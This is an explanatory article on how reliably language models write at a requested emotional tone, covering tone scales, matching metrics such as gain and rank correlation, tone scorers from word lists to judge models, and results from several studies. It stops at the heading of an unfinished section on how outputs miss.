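# How reliably language models write at the emotional tone a prompt asks for

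## What a tone level is and what counts as hitting it

A large language model writes text in reply to a prompt. The models behind chatbots and writing tools are instruction-tuned, meaning their developers first trained them on raw text and then trained them further to follow requests. Many requests specify how the text should sound as well as what it should say. A shop may want refund emails that sound very warm, and a game writer may want a guard who is slightly annoyed at the first insult and furious at the third. The requested tone is the emotional tone the prompt asks for, and the generated tone is the emotional tone of the output, as judged by readers or a measuring model.

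The two can fail to match in several ways. The guard may sound equally annoyed at both insults, sound angrier at the third but far from furious, or get the tone right four times in five and sound cheerful the fifth. A developer would fix each of these faults differently, and a single score can hide any of them.

### Tone and content

Tone is the emotional manner in which a text conveys its content. A writer can break bad news to a traveller cheerfully ("There's a seat for you at six! Your four o'clock flight isn't going") or flatly ("Your four o'clock flight is not going. You have a seat at six"), and both versions give the same two facts. Research on text style transfer depends on this separation of tone from content. *Evaluating the Smooth Control of Attribute Intensity in Text Generation with LLMs* (Zhou, Yao and colleagues, 2024) describes the aim of this research as controlling a text's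 style while preserving its content.

There is some direct evidence that a model can change the manner of its writing while keeping the content. *Usage-Modulated Sentiment Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) reports an experiment that steered Llama, Meta's family of open models, towards a formal, casual or enthusiastic tone by adding a chosen direction to the model's internal activations as it wrote. Of 152 steered outputs, 150 kept the positive or negative verdict that the prompt had asked for. The test is narrow, because a verdict is only the coarsest part of content and formality is hardly an emotion.

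Readers don't always separate tone from subject. Most people will find a cheerful account of a death callous, whatever the writer intended. The distinction also complicates measurement, because a scorer that counts pleasant and unpleasant words will give the airline's notice of the cancelled flight a lower score, however cheerfully it is worded.

### Named emotions and the valence-arousal plane

Researchers describe tone in two main ways, both of which they took over from psychology.

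One way is to name the emotion. The usual list comes from the psychologist Ekman, whose *An Argument for Basic Emotions* (1992) discusses six: anger, fear, sadness, enjoyment, disgust and surprise. Ekman had once believed that a single scale from pleasant to unpleasant could capture the differences among emotions, but changed his mind after finding facial expressions that people in different cultures seemed to recognise. He treats each of the six as a family of related states; he and a colleague had catalogued more than 60 facial expressions of anger alone. He also cites work suggesting that most emotion words describe either the intensity of a basic emotion or the circumstances that caused it. On that view, "annoyed" and "furious" are both words for anger at different strengths, so a label often implies a strength even when the user hasn't thought of one.

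The other way is to place the tone on two axes. Valence is how pleasant or unpleasant the expressed state is, and arousal is how activated or calm it is. Russell (1980), in *A Circumplex Model of Affect*, had 36 students sort 28 emotion words into eight categories and then arrange the categories in a circle so that opposite feelings faced each other. Ten produced exactly the circle Russell had predicted, and most of the others came close. On the resulting map, "happy" is nearly pure pleasure, while "excited" is about equal parts pleasure and arousal.

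The second axis, from calm to excited, separates tones that are about equally unpleasant. In *Don't Get Too Excited*, Fazzi, Heinrich and colleagues (2025) prepared opening lines for simulated characters in 25 emotional states. A very negative, very calm character says, "Oh it's you again. Why bother?" A very negative, very excited one says, "Oh, fantastic! Another disaster waiting to happen!"

Neither scheme was made for generated text. Ekman's best evidence concerns faces, and Russell's concerns how people sort words and report their moods. Russell's map places "angry" and "afraid" close together because both combine displeasure with high arousal, so an output could match the requested point and still read as the wrong emotion. Named emotions avoid that problem but don't include a measure of how far apart two emotions are, so sadness in place of disgust can only be scored as a miss, not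 as a near or distant one.

A tone level is a step on a scale of tone, which may follow an axis of the plane or the strength of one named emotion. Zhou and colleagues built such a scale for anger. They had GPT-4 pick the angrier sentence in many pairs, turned the results into ratings and divided the ratings into ten bins. "Let's work on this issue together" falls in the lowest bin, "I'm quite upset about this" in the sixth, and "I won't tolerate this madness!" in the highest.

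### How a request states the tone

The simplest way to request a tone is to name it ("write an angry reply"). Adding an adverb of degree specifies a level. Zhou and colleagues tested prompts that ranged from "extremely not" angry through "a little bit" to "extremely". A number allows finer steps, as in "7 out of 10 for anger" or a valence of 0.5 on a scale from -1 to 1. The last option is to show the model example sentences in the desired tone without naming it.

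Some prompts combine these forms. Fazzi and colleagues translated numbers between 0 and 1 into words before prompting, so a valence of 0.8 or more became "very positive (pleasant)" and an arousal below 0.2 became "very calm". In some runs they added example utterances. They reasoned that language models cannot map raw numbers onto emotional states, but they did not test this, and later results suggest it does not hold in general. In *SENSESHIFT*, Masoudian, Frohmann and colleagues (2026) asked models to replace one sentence of a story with a sentence at a stated numerical sentiment. The correlation between the sentiment requested and the sentiment produced was only 0.15 for Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google, but 0.79 for OSS-120B, the largest model they prompted.

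The experimenter has to decide how angry "very angry" is and what 0.5 sounds like, because language fixes neither. The number is exact only relative to the chosen scale, even though it looks more precise than the adverb. Zhou and colleagues drew a straight line from the lowest rating they wanted to the highest, and expected each of the ten levels to sit at its proportional place along it. That is a reasonable convention, but another laboratory could choose a different line and measure a different error in the same text.

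Older systems set the tone through separate controls instead of the prompt. Ghosh, Chollet and colleagues (2017), in *Affect-LM*, trained a neural network on transcribed telephone conversations and gave it two controls, an emotion category and a strength written β. The network scores every candidate for the next word, and Affect-LM adds β times an emotion term to that score, so that β = 0 gives an ordinary model and a very large β gives emotional words with no grammar. Raters found that the intended emotion grew with β and that grammar suffered mostly at the highest settings, but they could not tell the angry sentences from sad or anxious ones. Control codes came next, notably in the 2019 model CTRL, where a marker at the start of the text sets what kind of text the model writes. Guided decoding instead leaves the trained model unchanged and adjusts its word choices as it writes. *Adapting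 a Language Model for Controlled Affective Text Generation* (2020) did this with an emotion category and an intensity setting, favouring words that human annotators had rated close to the chosen intensity. Instruction tuning then made these methods optional, since users could just ask for a tone. Zhou and colleagues compared asking with editing a model's internal representations, on open models of 2023, and found that asking did about as well or better. Research on steering models directly continues. In *The Effectiveness of Style Vectors for Steering Large Language Models* (2026), people read texts steered towards the six basic emotions at eight strengths, from 0 to 0.35, because beyond 0.35 the text often became incoherent. Such a scale has a true zero, where the model runs unaltered, while a word like "slightly" in a prompt has no fixed reference point.

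### The user's own tone

The user's tone is the mood in which a prompt is written, which is separate from the tone the prompt requests. "I am very angry. Where is my parcel?" expresses anger but doesn't request an angry reply. Someone who writes "Write a very angry letter about my parcel" is requesting an angry tone but may not be angry.

Much of the research on "prompt tone" covers only the user's tone. In *Mind Your Tone*, Dobariya and Kumar (2026) put polite, rude or threatening phrases in front of multiple-choice questions and counted correct answers. The effect was sometimes large. On 570 exam questions, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite scored 73.0% after polite phrases and 60.5% after flattery. In their smaller test, the model had to reply with a single letter, so its replies had no emotional tone to judge. They say that by tone they mean only the range from rude to polite. *Does Tone Change the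 Answer?* (2025) and *No Universal Courtesy* (Mehta, Saxena and colleagues, 2026) also vary the politeness of the prompt, the latter across three languages.

Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026) study emotion more directly in *Do Emotions in Prompts Matter?*, which makes their result easier to misread. They graded their prefixes from "I am angry" to "I am very angry" and "I am extremely angry", using adverbs that a tone request might also use. But the prefixes describe the user's emotion, and the study measured accuracy on tests such as medical exam questions. Accuracy mostly changed little, which isn't evidence either way on whether a model can write an extremely angry paragraph.

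A study of the user's tone can be relevant to generated tone if it examines the tone of the replies. Bardol (2025), in *ChatGPT Reads Your Tone and Responds Accordingly*, gave GPT-4 52 questions, each in a neutral, a positive and a negative wording, and reported that it tends to answer negative prompts in a neutral or positive way. The evidence is weak because GPT-4 rated its own answers, and was instructed to rate whether each took an affirmative, negative or neutral position on the question. "No, AI cannot replace teachers" counts as negative however kindly the model phrases it, so the rating measures content rather than tone. The abstract's figures for negative prompts (about 14% negative answers, 58% neutral, 28% positive) are actually the totals for all 156 prompts. The paper's table gives 11.5%, 53.8% and 34.6% for the negative ones.

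A prompt often contains both a requested tone and the tone of the user's own message. For example, a furious customer may write to a model whose standing instructions from the developer call for a calm reply. A test of tone control has to score the reply on how well it matches the requested tone, and it should either hold the customer's mood fixed or vary it deliberately.

### Five questions about a match

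Suppose a model has written texts at several requested tone levels, and a scorer has rated each text on the same scale as the requests. We can then ask five questions.

Accuracy measures whether the direction is right. It is the share of outputs that show the requested emotion or fall on the requested side of neutral, so it depends on which scores count as neutral. Masoudian and colleagues count scores from -0.2 to 0.2 as neutral, while the usual range for their scorer is -0.05 to 0.05. A faintly pleased sentence that scores 0.1 is therefore neutral under their rule but positive under the usual one.

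Rank correlation, which Fazzi and colleagues use, measures whether the output levels are in the same order as the requested levels. It ranks the requests and the outputs separately and compares the two rankings. It is 1 if every higher request brings a higher output, however small the increase, and -1 if the order is exactly reversed. The more familiar Pearson correlation measures how closely the points follow a straight line. As long as the line rises, its steepness makes no difference.

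Is the strength right? This calls for the steepness itself. Gain is the slope of generated tone against requested tone. For requests $t_1, \dots, t_n$ with outputs $y_1, \dots, y_n$, and with $\bar t$ and $\bar y$ for their averages, the least-squares slope is

$$\text{gain} = \frac{\sum_i (t_i - \bar t)(y_i - \bar y)}{\sum_i (t_i - \bar t)^2}.$$

A gain of 1 means the output's tone changes as much as the requested tone does, and a gain of 0 means it doesn't change. A gain between 0 and 1 is called undershoot, because the tone moves in the requested direction but by less than requested. Kim and Khalid (2026) proposed gain as a test of emotional intensity in *You Can't Prefer Emotions You Don't Sample*. They compute the slope separately for each prompt and then average over prompts. Unlike correlation, gain requires requests and outputs to be on a common scale, which is one reason correlation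 is more popular.

The mean offset, which is the average of output minus request, is a check for a constant offset. If it is positive on the valence axis, the texts are on average more pleasant than requested. It is easiest to interpret when the requests balance around neutral. If the experimenter asks only for happy texts, a model with low gain and no bias toward pleasant or unpleasant text will still show a negative offset, because every text falls short of the request.

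The standard deviation of the outputs at a single requested level measures how much their tone varies. This matters because a customer reads a single email, and individual texts can miss badly even when the average is excellent. An off-target output is one whose tone is clearly not the one requested. A model can produce a fair number of these without lowering its correlation much.

### A worked example

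In this invented example, a user asks for five levels of valence, from -1 (very unpleasant) to 1 (very pleasant), and gets one text for each.

| Requested valence | Generated valence | Output minus request |
|---|---|---|
| -1 | -0.15 | +0.85 |
| -0.5 | -0.025 | +0.475 |
| 0 | 0.10 | +0.10 |
| 0.5 | 0.225 | -0.275 |
| 1 | 0.35 | -0.65 |

The outputs rise in perfect order and lie exactly on a straight line, so both kinds of correlation equal 1, even though the user who asked for the most unpleasant text possible received text only slightly below neutral. Masoudian and colleagues describe a correlation of 1 as "perfect linear adherence to the control signal", but outputs can have a perfect linear relationship with the requested levels without matching them.

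Gain shows the fault. The requests average 0 and the outputs average 0.10, so the top of the formula comes to 0.625 and the bottom to 2.5, which gives a gain of 0.25. The output moves a quarter as far as the user asked. The mean offset is 0.10, a slight lean towards the pleasant. The two faults add up at the unpleasant end and partly cancel at the pleasant end, which is why the request for -1 misses by 0.85 and the request for 1 by only 0.65. (The combination is not far-fetched: Kim and Khalid report a correlation of 0.94 beside a gain of 0.26 in a Llama model that they had trained to hit valence targets.)

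Whether an output counts as having the right direction depends on how wide the neutral band is. Each of the four non-neutral requests produced an output on the correct side of zero. But if scores from -0.2 to 0.2 count as neutral, both unpleasant texts are neutral and accuracy drops to three out of five.

Many studies report one overall figure, the mean absolute error, which is the average size of the miss with its sign ignored. Here it is 0.47. A model that ignored the request and always wrote perfectly neutral text would have an error of 0.60 on these five requests, so the invented model is only modestly better, despite its perfect correlation. The error figure also doesn't show what to fix. Removing the lean of 0.10 from every output would lower the error only to 0.45, because nearly all of it is undershoot. A developer who knew the line could compensate over part of the range, for example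 by requesting 0.8 to get 0.3, but no permitted request would get above 0.35.

The choice of measure can change which model looks better. On restaurant and service reviews, Masoudian and colleagues found a higher correlation for Gemma 2 9B than for GPT-4o mini (0.53 against 0.48), but a smaller mean absolute error for GPT-4o mini (0.42 against 0.44). The gaps are small, but choosing between the two models would depend on whether it matters more to get the order of tone levels right or to land close to the requested level.

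Mean absolute error is also calculated in two ways. Masoudian and colleagues average the errors of individual sentences, so scatter counts against the model. Zhou and colleagues average the outputs at each level before measuring the distance from the target, so a text that is too angry can cancel out one that is too mild. They therefore report scatter separately. On requests for anger, with the wording chosen to suit each model, GPT-4's averages were closer to target than those of Llama 2 13B (an error of 0.51 against 0.72), but its individual outputs scattered more (1.03 against 0.68).

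Scatter does the most harm when gain is low. In the invented example, neighbouring levels are 0.125 apart. If the model's texts at each level spread around the value in the table in a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.125, two texts from neighbouring levels will come out in the wrong order about 24% of the time. With a gain of 1, the levels would be 0.5 apart, and the same scatter would reverse about two pairs in a thousand.

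## How the tone of an output is measured

The scorer, rather than the model, could have caused any of the faults in the worked example. A scorer that rates every text as slightly more pleasant than it is produces a mean offset. Random scoring errors add scatter and lower the correlation. A scorer that rates strong texts as milder than readers do lowers the gain. A developer who sees a miss therefore needs to know how the scorer works and how often it is wrong.

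Researchers measure tone with word lists, trained classifiers, regressors, judge models and human readers. These methods can disagree about a sentence such as "At least it isn't a horrible book." Most people will read it as faint praise, perhaps ironic, although its only emotional word, "horrible", is harsh.

### Word lists

Tone can be measured with a word list that gives each word a score, by adding up the scores of the listed words that appear in a text. Hutto and Gilbert (2014) describe a common list, *VADER*, which has just over 7,500 words, slang terms and emoticons. Ten people rated each entry from -4 to 4. "Good" has a score of 1.9 and "horrible" has -2.5. Five rules then adjust the scores. Exclamation marks, capitals and adverbs of degree change the strength, "but" gives more weight to what follows, and a negation in the three words before an entry flips the sign of its score.

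In the book sentence, VADER finds "horrible" with "isn't" shortly before it. The version in NLTK, a Python toolkit for language processing, multiplies a negated score by -0.74, so -2.5 becomes 1.85. VADER then squeezes the sum $s$ into the range from -1 to 1:

$$\text{score} = \frac{s}{\sqrt{s^2 + 15}} = \frac{1.85}{\sqrt{1.85^2 + 15}} \approx 0.431.$$

This matches the output printed in vaderSentiment's *Python Code Example*, where "The book was good" gets 0.440. VADER thus hardly distinguishes grudging praise from plain praise. The rule also scores the denial of a harsher insult as higher praise. *Incorrect results for sentences containing negations* (2019), a bug report on GitHub, reports that "Not the worst show I've seen" scored 0.51. VADER has no general way of detecting irony, though the list includes "yeah right" as a fixed phrase worth -2.

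The squeezing formula, which keeps every score below 1, matters for graded requests because a longer text can seem more intense just by having more pleasant words. A single "great" (rated 3.1) scores 0.62, while five uses of "good" in one passage score 0.93.

VADER does well on tweets. Its scores correlated at 0.881 with the average of 20 human raters, almost the same as an individual rater's 0.888. Other kinds of text are harder. *A Multi-Branch Feature Fusion Approach for Health Misinformation Detection and Propagation* (2026) reports misleading scores for sarcasm, quoted claims and distressing events described in neutral language, but had no human labels with which to count them. *AIPsy-Affect* (2026) ran VADER on short stories that convey an emotion without naming it. The scores reflected words such as "death" and "withdrawal" (from a bank account), which describe the stories' content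 rather than their tone.

Hutto and Gilbert count VADER scores from -0.05 to 0.05 as neutral, but vaderSentiment's *About the Scoring* gives the range as -0.5 to 0.5, probably because of a misplaced decimal point. A developer who used the wider range would classify "The book was good" as neutral.

### Classifiers

An emotion classifier learns from texts that people have labelled. For a new text, it computes a probability for each label and reports the most probable one. It can learn that "at least it isn't" tends to introduce faint praise, if its training texts contain enough such phrases. But it can only choose among the labels it has. If those are joy, anger, fear, sadness and neutral, it will probably label the book sentence neutral, and the result won't show that the praise is grudging. The probability measures the classifier's confidence in a label rather than the strength of the emotion,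 though the two are easy to confuse. A mildly annoyed sentence can score 0.9 for anger.

An instruction-tuned model can do the same job without special training if the prompt lists the labels. For *StepWrite*, a voice-driven writing tool, El Alaoui, Peng and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4.1 sort 350 messages into 14 tones. It matched the human label for 91.7% of them, but its accuracy varied widely between tones. In the table, recall is the share of messages with a given tone that the model identified, precision is the share of messages it assigned to that tone that belonged there, and F1 combines the two.

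| Tone | Messages | Recall | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apologetic | 22 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Formal | 83 | 0.96 | 0.85 | 0.90 |
| Curious | 24 | 0.75 | 1.00 | 0.86 |
| Urgent | 21 | 0.95 | 0.74 | 0.83 |
| Assertive | 19 | 0.42 | 1.00 | 0.59 |

The classifier identified only 8 of the 19 assertive messages. At that rate, if a writing tool produced only assertive emails, the classifier would wrongly label more than half of them as not assertive.

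The measured share of outputs with a given tone can be corrected if the classifier's error rates are known. If the classifier detects a tone with recall $r$ and wrongly reports it in a share $f$ of other texts, and it finds the tone in a share $q$ of the outputs, the true share is $(q - f)/(r - f)$. For "assertive", $f$ is about 0, so a measured 30% corresponds to roughly 71%. The correction requires accurate error rates, and 19 messages is a small sample for estimating them. The researchers also wrote 150 of the 350 messages themselves, because real university emails contained few examples of the rarer tones. Texts written to illustrate a tone are probably easier to classify than ordinary ones.

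Errors can also depend on who wrote the text. *Automatic Classifiers Underdetect Emotions Expressed by Men* (Smirnov, Aroyehun and colleagues, 2026) tested word lists, classifiers and language models against the mood labels that people had attached to more than a million of their own posts. Every type of instrument made more errors on men's posts. The gap was small for "annoyed" and "angry" but among the largest for "furious". The study used posts written by people, but the same bias could affect a test that compares male and female characters written by a model.

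### Regressors

A regressor gives numbers instead of a label. Kim (2026), in *VA-DPO*, added two outputs to RoBERTa-large, a pretrained language model, one for valence and one for arousal, and trained the network to reduce the squared difference between these outputs and human ratings. Mendes and Martins (2023), in *Quantifying Valence and Arousal in Text with Multilingual Pre-trained Transformers*, trained regressors for several languages and found that model size made a significant difference. Because a regressor processes the whole sentence and has no fixed rule for "isn't", it could place the book sentence close to neutral, where many readers would put it.

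The ratings usually come from EmoBank, a collection of 10,062 English sentences from headlines, blogs, fiction, letters and other genres. Buechel and Hahn (2017) had online workers rate valence, arousal and dominance (the sense of being in control) on five-point scales illustrated with cartoon figures. For each sentence, five workers judged the writer's emotion and five others judged the emotion it would evoke in an average reader.

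The workers agreed only moderately. An individual's ratings correlated with the sentence averages at 0.70 to 0.74 for valence and 0.58 to 0.60 for arousal, and these figures are somewhat inflated because each average includes the individual's own rating. *Is Sentiment Banana-Shaped?* (2026) reports a stricter statistic, Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement at chance level. Alpha was 0.34 for valence and 0.25 for arousal, apparently with the writer and reader ratings pooled.

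A regressor trained on these averages has the same weakness. The one Kim and Khalid used reached a concordance correlation of 0.79 with human ratings for valence but only 0.55 for arousal. (Concordance correlation is lower than ordinary correlation if the scores are offset or compressed.) They acknowledge that some of the instability in their arousal results may be measurement noise.

### Judge models

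A judge model receives a prompt containing the text and a question, such as "How angry is this, from 1 to 10?" It can also compare two texts and pick the angrier one. Zhou and colleagues used such comparisons to obtain their Elo ratings, a system also used to rank chess players. A judge can use context that the other automatic instruments lack. For example, it may recognise the book sentence as an insult if the prompt says it comes from a review of a close friend's novel.

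Language models used as judges do not always agree closely with human ratings, even on plain sentences. In *LLMs Capture Emotion Labels, Not Emotion Uncertainty* (2026), several judge models' ratings of EmoBank sentences correlated with human ratings at 0.49 to 0.67 for valence. For arousal, the correlation for Qwen3-8B, a small open model, was 0.19. If a writing model produced texts like EmoBank's and human readers rated their arousal exactly as requested, Qwen3-8B's ratings would still correlate with the requested levels at only 0.19.

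Higher correlations between model and human ratings often come from easier material. *Large Language Models are Highly Aligned with Human Ratings of Emotional Stimuli* (2025) reports correlations of 0.89 for valence and 0.81 for arousal with GPT-4o, but the items were photographs. GPT-4o's ratings also varied less than people's, so repeated ratings from it can't replace ratings from many readers.

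A model's judgment of tone can depend on how the question is asked. In *Systematic Bias in Large Language Models*, Lu, Zhang and Wang (2025) had five models from 2024, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B, play survey respondents and judge the same 213 news headlines in four question formats. When the models rated the headlines from 1 to 6, 39.9% of the ratings were on the positive side. When they had to choose between positive and negative, using the arbitrary letters K and L as answers, 24.6% of the answers were positive. They answered "Yes" to "Is this headline positive?" 23.2% of the time, but "No" to "Is this headline negative?" 59.3% of the time.

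The size of the shift differed considerably between models. On the six-point scale, Lu and colleagues found that models did not consistently rate higher or lower than human raters, and each model's ratings correlated with the human ratings at 0.62 or more. These results give developers a reason to ask how warm a reply is on a scale, rather than with a yes-or-no question, and to keep the question's wording fixed when comparing two versions of a product.

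### Human readers

Other instruments are checked against human judgement, but raters need to be told whose emotion to judge. Buechel and Hahn distinguish the writer's emotion from the reader's with the example "Italy defeats France in the World Cup Final", a headline that may be neutral as written but still upset a French reader. A tone request is normally about the emotion the text expresses, so raters should judge that and not their own reaction. In EmoBank, however, ratings of the reader's emotion were stronger and correlated better with one another, which makes it tempting to ask about that instead.

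Even with the right question, readers often miss what a writer meant. For *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?* (2025), Li, Zhou and colleagues collected 729 social media posts whose writers had marked the emotions they expressed, from a list of 27 plus neutral. Other people labelled the same posts. Their average F1 across emotions was 0.32 if they shared the writer's age group, gender and race, and 0.28 if they did not. Language models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, reached 0.40. Fewer options make the task easier. Smirnov and colleagues also analysed 1,001 descriptions of emotional events with the emotion word removed. Readers choosing from seven emotions were wrong about 24% of the time for women's texts and 28% for men's.

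How well readers can identify tone also depends on the kind of text. In *ExpressivityBench* (Tint, Sagar and colleagues, 2026), students guessed the labels of human-written texts. Their guesses recovered 97% of the information in the labels for lines of dialogue that were cautionary, witty, apathetic or apologetic, but 24% for poems sorted into seven emotions.

In this kind of test, a model has no feelings to report, so the requested tone replaces the author's label. If readers can't reliably identify the emotion that human authors had in mind, a model shouldn't be judged against a perfect score.

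### Shared scorers and crowded scales

Some errors arise when an experiment uses the same scorer to improve a model's outputs and to measure them. Kim used a regressor to choose between candidate texts, trained Llama 3.1 8B to prefer the ones closer to the requested valence and arousal, and then measured the result with the same regressor. The average distance from the target fell from 0.138 with prompting alone to 0.092. But the model may have learned the regressor's errors, such as a word it overrates, instead of the tone. Kim therefore scored the same texts with a second regressor not used in training, and the distance fell from 0.163 to 0.097. The improvement wasn't specific to the first regressor, although both regressors had been trained on EmoBank and would share any mistakes in its ratings. The same problem arises without any training when a developer tries fifty prompts and keeps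 the one that a judge model scores highest.

A less obvious problem is that most EmoBank sentences are close to neutral. A regressor trained on them sees few examples of extreme tone and may compress its scores at the extremes. A test that takes its targets from the corpus will also have mostly mild ones, which favors a model that stays near neutral even when prompts call for stronger tone. The Llama model that Kim and Khalid trained had a valence gain of only 0.26 across the full range of requests, yet its average error on EmoBank targets was just 0.092.

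A model that judges tone can also get a low average error by keeping its ratings near the middle of the scale, where most texts fall. In *LLMs Capture Emotion Labels, Not Emotion Uncertainty*, Qwen3-8B had both the lowest average error for arousal and the lowest correlation, because it kept its ratings near the average. Spreading the requested levels evenly over the scale removes this advantage.

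### What a sound test includes

Testers should use a scorer that had no role in training the model or choosing the prompt, ideally one trained on different data. They should then check it against human readers on a sample of the actual outputs, at every requested level, since a scorer that works on tweets may fail on refund emails. Tint and colleagues chose their judge for its agreement with readers rather than for the most correct answers, because a judge more perceptive than people would credit a model for tones that no reader notices. GPT-4o gave the same answer as the students 92% of the time, and Llama 3.1 8B did so 72% of the time. One weakness is that GPT-4o was also among the models they tested.

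Human-written texts scored on the same scale show what a good result looks like. If people asked for a "very warm" refund email produce texts that average 0.6, then 0.6 is a fairer target for the model than 1. The writers need to get the same request as the model. Tint and colleagues compared model output with existing poems, which favours the models because they were told to convey one listed emotion and avoid the other six, while the poets presumably had no such list in mind.

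When a text's score doesn't match the requested tone, these checks help to find the cause. If an independent scorer and human readers both rate the text as too mild, and people given the same request write something stronger, the fault is in the text. If only the scorer rates it as too mild, the scorer needs fixing first.

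## Requests for a named emotion, and the outputs that miss it

When a prompt names one emotion, the first thing to check is whether the output expresses it at all. In *Evaluating Prompt Engineering Strategies for Sentiment Control in AI-Generated Texts*, Sahler and Jentzsch (2025) tested such requests on gpt-3.5-turbo, an OpenAI model from 2023. A typical prompt was "Answer the following question expressing disgust. What is the capital of France?" Half of their 80 questions were factual, like this one, and half left room for a personal answer. For each prompt design, they asked every question once for each of Ekman's six emotions, which gave 480 replies. A classifier then labelled the emotion in each reply.

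The researchers also asked the model the 80 questions without requesting an emotion. The classifier labelled 55 of those replies neutral, 23 joyful, one angry and one fearful. If the model had ignored every request and repeated these replies for each of the six emotions, 25 of the 480 replies would have matched the requested emotion, or about 5%, far below the actual result. But 21 of the 23 joyful replies were to the 40 open questions. The model therefore answers open questions joyfully about half the time without being asked, so a joyful reply to one of them may not be a response to the request (a later section covers this lean towards pleasant text).

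### What GPT-3.5 managed

| What the model was given | Score |
|---|---|
| Plain instruction | 0.738 |
| Instruction and a persona called Paul | 0.739 |
| Instruction to explain step by step how the reply expresses the emotion (best of three versions) | 0.533 |
| Six examples by one human writer | 0.785 |
| Six examples written by Llama 2 | 0.605 |
| Six lines from a dataset of labelled conversations | 0.533 |
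| Six human examples with explanations | 0.697 |
| Fine-tuning on 96 human-written examples | 0.743 |

The worst prompt scored 0.457. These figures are weighted F1 scores, which combine recall and precision, not the share of requests that succeeded. For disgust, recall is the share of requests for disgust that produced a disgusted reply, and precision is the share of disgusted replies for which the prompt had requested disgust. Every emotion had the same number of requests, so the weighted score is the simple average of the six emotions' F1 scores.

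No prompt asks for a neutral reply, so a neutral reply lowers the score less than a wrong emotion does. Suppose a model misses 20 of its 80 requests for disgust and gets every other request right. If those 20 replies are neutral, only the recall for disgust falls, and the score is 0.976. If they sound angry, the precision for anger falls too, and the score is 0.958. The hit rate is 95.8% in both cases.

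The gap widens as misses become more common. If every miss is neutral and the misses are spread evenly over the emotions, precision is 1 and a score of $F$ corresponds to a hit rate of

$$r = \frac{F}{2 - F}.$$

For the best prompt, that is 0.785/1.215, or about 65%. If every miss is instead a wrong emotion, again spread evenly, the hit rate is 78.5%. The plain instruction's score of 0.738 could likewise correspond to a hit rate anywhere from 58% to 74%. The paper gives each prompt one score across all six emotions, so we can't tell whether disgust was harder than joy.

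The advantage of human-written examples is less certain than the table suggests. Sahler and Jentzsch tried more than twenty prompts and used the same classifier to choose the best one and to report its score, which inflates that score. A different set of six human examples, by another writer and in another order, scored 0.645, well below the plain instruction. All 60 available human examples together scored 0.742. The choice of examples therefore made about three times as much difference as having examples at all. When the examples contained emojis and hashtags, the model's replies did too.

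Step-by-step reasoning did poorly because at least one version of the prompt had the model answer first and explain afterwards, when the explanation could no longer improve the wording. On factual questions, the model often gave a one-word answer and followed it with an argument that the word expressed the requested emotion, sometimes using the same word for several emotions. Later reasoning models write out their reasoning before the answer, so this experiment is poor evidence about them.

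### Results from newer models

Small open models did much better in *Do LLMs "Feel"?* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), which mainly studies how models represent emotion internally. Its prompting baseline gave models an instruction such as "Always reply in anger", followed by a short first-person account of an everyday event. A third of the events turned out well, a third badly and a third neither way, so a model often had to react angrily to good news. The table shows the percentage of replies that matched the requested emotion, out of 480 for each emotion and model.

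| Requested emotion | Llama 3.2 3B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Anger | 100.0 | 95.8 |
| Surprise | 97.5 | 94.2 |
| Fear | 99.6 | 93.5 |
| Happiness | 97.5 | 90.8 |
| Disgust | 99.4 | 88.3 |
| Sadness | 99.8 | 87.3 |

Llama missed the requested emotion in about 30 of 2,880 replies, and Qwen missed it in about 240. No emotion was hard for both models. Sadness was Qwen's weakest emotion but one of Llama's strongest. Neither model did better with happiness than with other emotions.

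The model with 3 billion parameters was scored more leniently than GPT-3.5 and on different material, so its result doesn't show that it solved a problem GPT-3.5 could not. Wang and colleagues told the judge model, GPT-4o-mini, which emotion the prompt had requested and asked whether the style matched. A reply that mixes anger with disgust can then pass as either, while a classifier that isn't given the requested emotion has to choose one. Classifiers also make mistakes, and one of the same general type, used in *The Effectiveness of Style Vectors for Steering Large Language Models*, had a reported accuracy of 66%. The difference in material matters because it is easier to sound sad about a failed project than about a fact such as the capital of France.

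ExpressivityBench, the benchmark by Tint and colleagues, sets a harder task. The model must write a poem that conveys one of seven emotions (sadness, love, peace, joy, courage, surprise or hate) without naming it or conveying any of the other six. GPT-4o then guesses the emotion from the list. The score is how many bits of information the guesses carry about the requested emotions. Perfect guessing would give $\log_2 7$, about 2.81 bits.

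GPT-4o's poems scored between 2.12 and 2.24 bits (a 95% interval), GPT-4.1's between 1.65 and 1.80, and those of Llama 2 7B, the weakest of the seven models, between 1.43 and 1.59. By Fano's inequality, these scores limit the hit rate to about 92% for GPT-4o and 83% for GPT-4.1, so the grader assigned the wrong emotion to at least about one in six of GPT-4.1's poems. The true hit rates could be lower, because the score depends on how consistently the grader's labels follow the requested emotions, even if the two don't match. A model whose joy poems all read as love and whose love poems all read as joy could still score perfectly.

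The human poems, whose writers had no such instructions, scored only 0.72 to 0.85 bits. Tint and colleagues wonder whether the models overdo the emotion. They quote a line GPT-4o wrote for joy, which is clearly joyful but which few people would write: "My heart bursts with radiant sunshine and glittering laughter spilling through every pore."

The models came close to the maximum score when the tones were fewer and more distinct. When asked for a line of dialogue that was cautionary, witty, apathetic or apologetic, six of the seven models scored within 6% of the human-written lines, and the seventh, Llama 2, reached 84% of the human score. The human-written lines conveyed more than 90% of the available information.

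*Is AI Catching Up to Human Expression?* (Alsadhan, 2026) reports a much lower figure. Six models, including GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3, each wrote 1,000 tweets for each of ten emotions and related tones, such as irony, without using the emotion's name or its synonyms. A classifier trained on human writing scored an F1 of 0.77 on other human texts but only 0.18 on the models' tweets. A classifier trained on the models' tweets scored 0.77 on them and 0.21 on the human texts. The tweets therefore contained regular signs of the requested emotion, but these differed from the signs in the human texts. One likely reason is that the human writers could use the words the models had to avoid, and a classifier trained on human writing would rely on those words.

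Alsadhan also gives results by emotion. With the classifier trained on the models' own tweets, GPT-4o averaged 0.95 and Llama 3 averaged 0.72, with Llama 3 scoring lowest on irony (0.57), sarcasm (0.62), trust (0.65) and anger (0.66). With the classifier trained on human writing, the highest score was GPT-4o's 0.75 for disgust. That score is hard to interpret because the paper's table of human datasets lists no texts labelled as disgust.

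GPT-4.1, from April 2025, is the newest commercial model in these comparisons, including those published in 2026, so the results don't establish a miss rate for the frontier models of late 2026. They show that a single model's measured miss rate can be 1% or 20% depending on the scorer, the task and whether the model may use the emotion's name.

### How outputs miss

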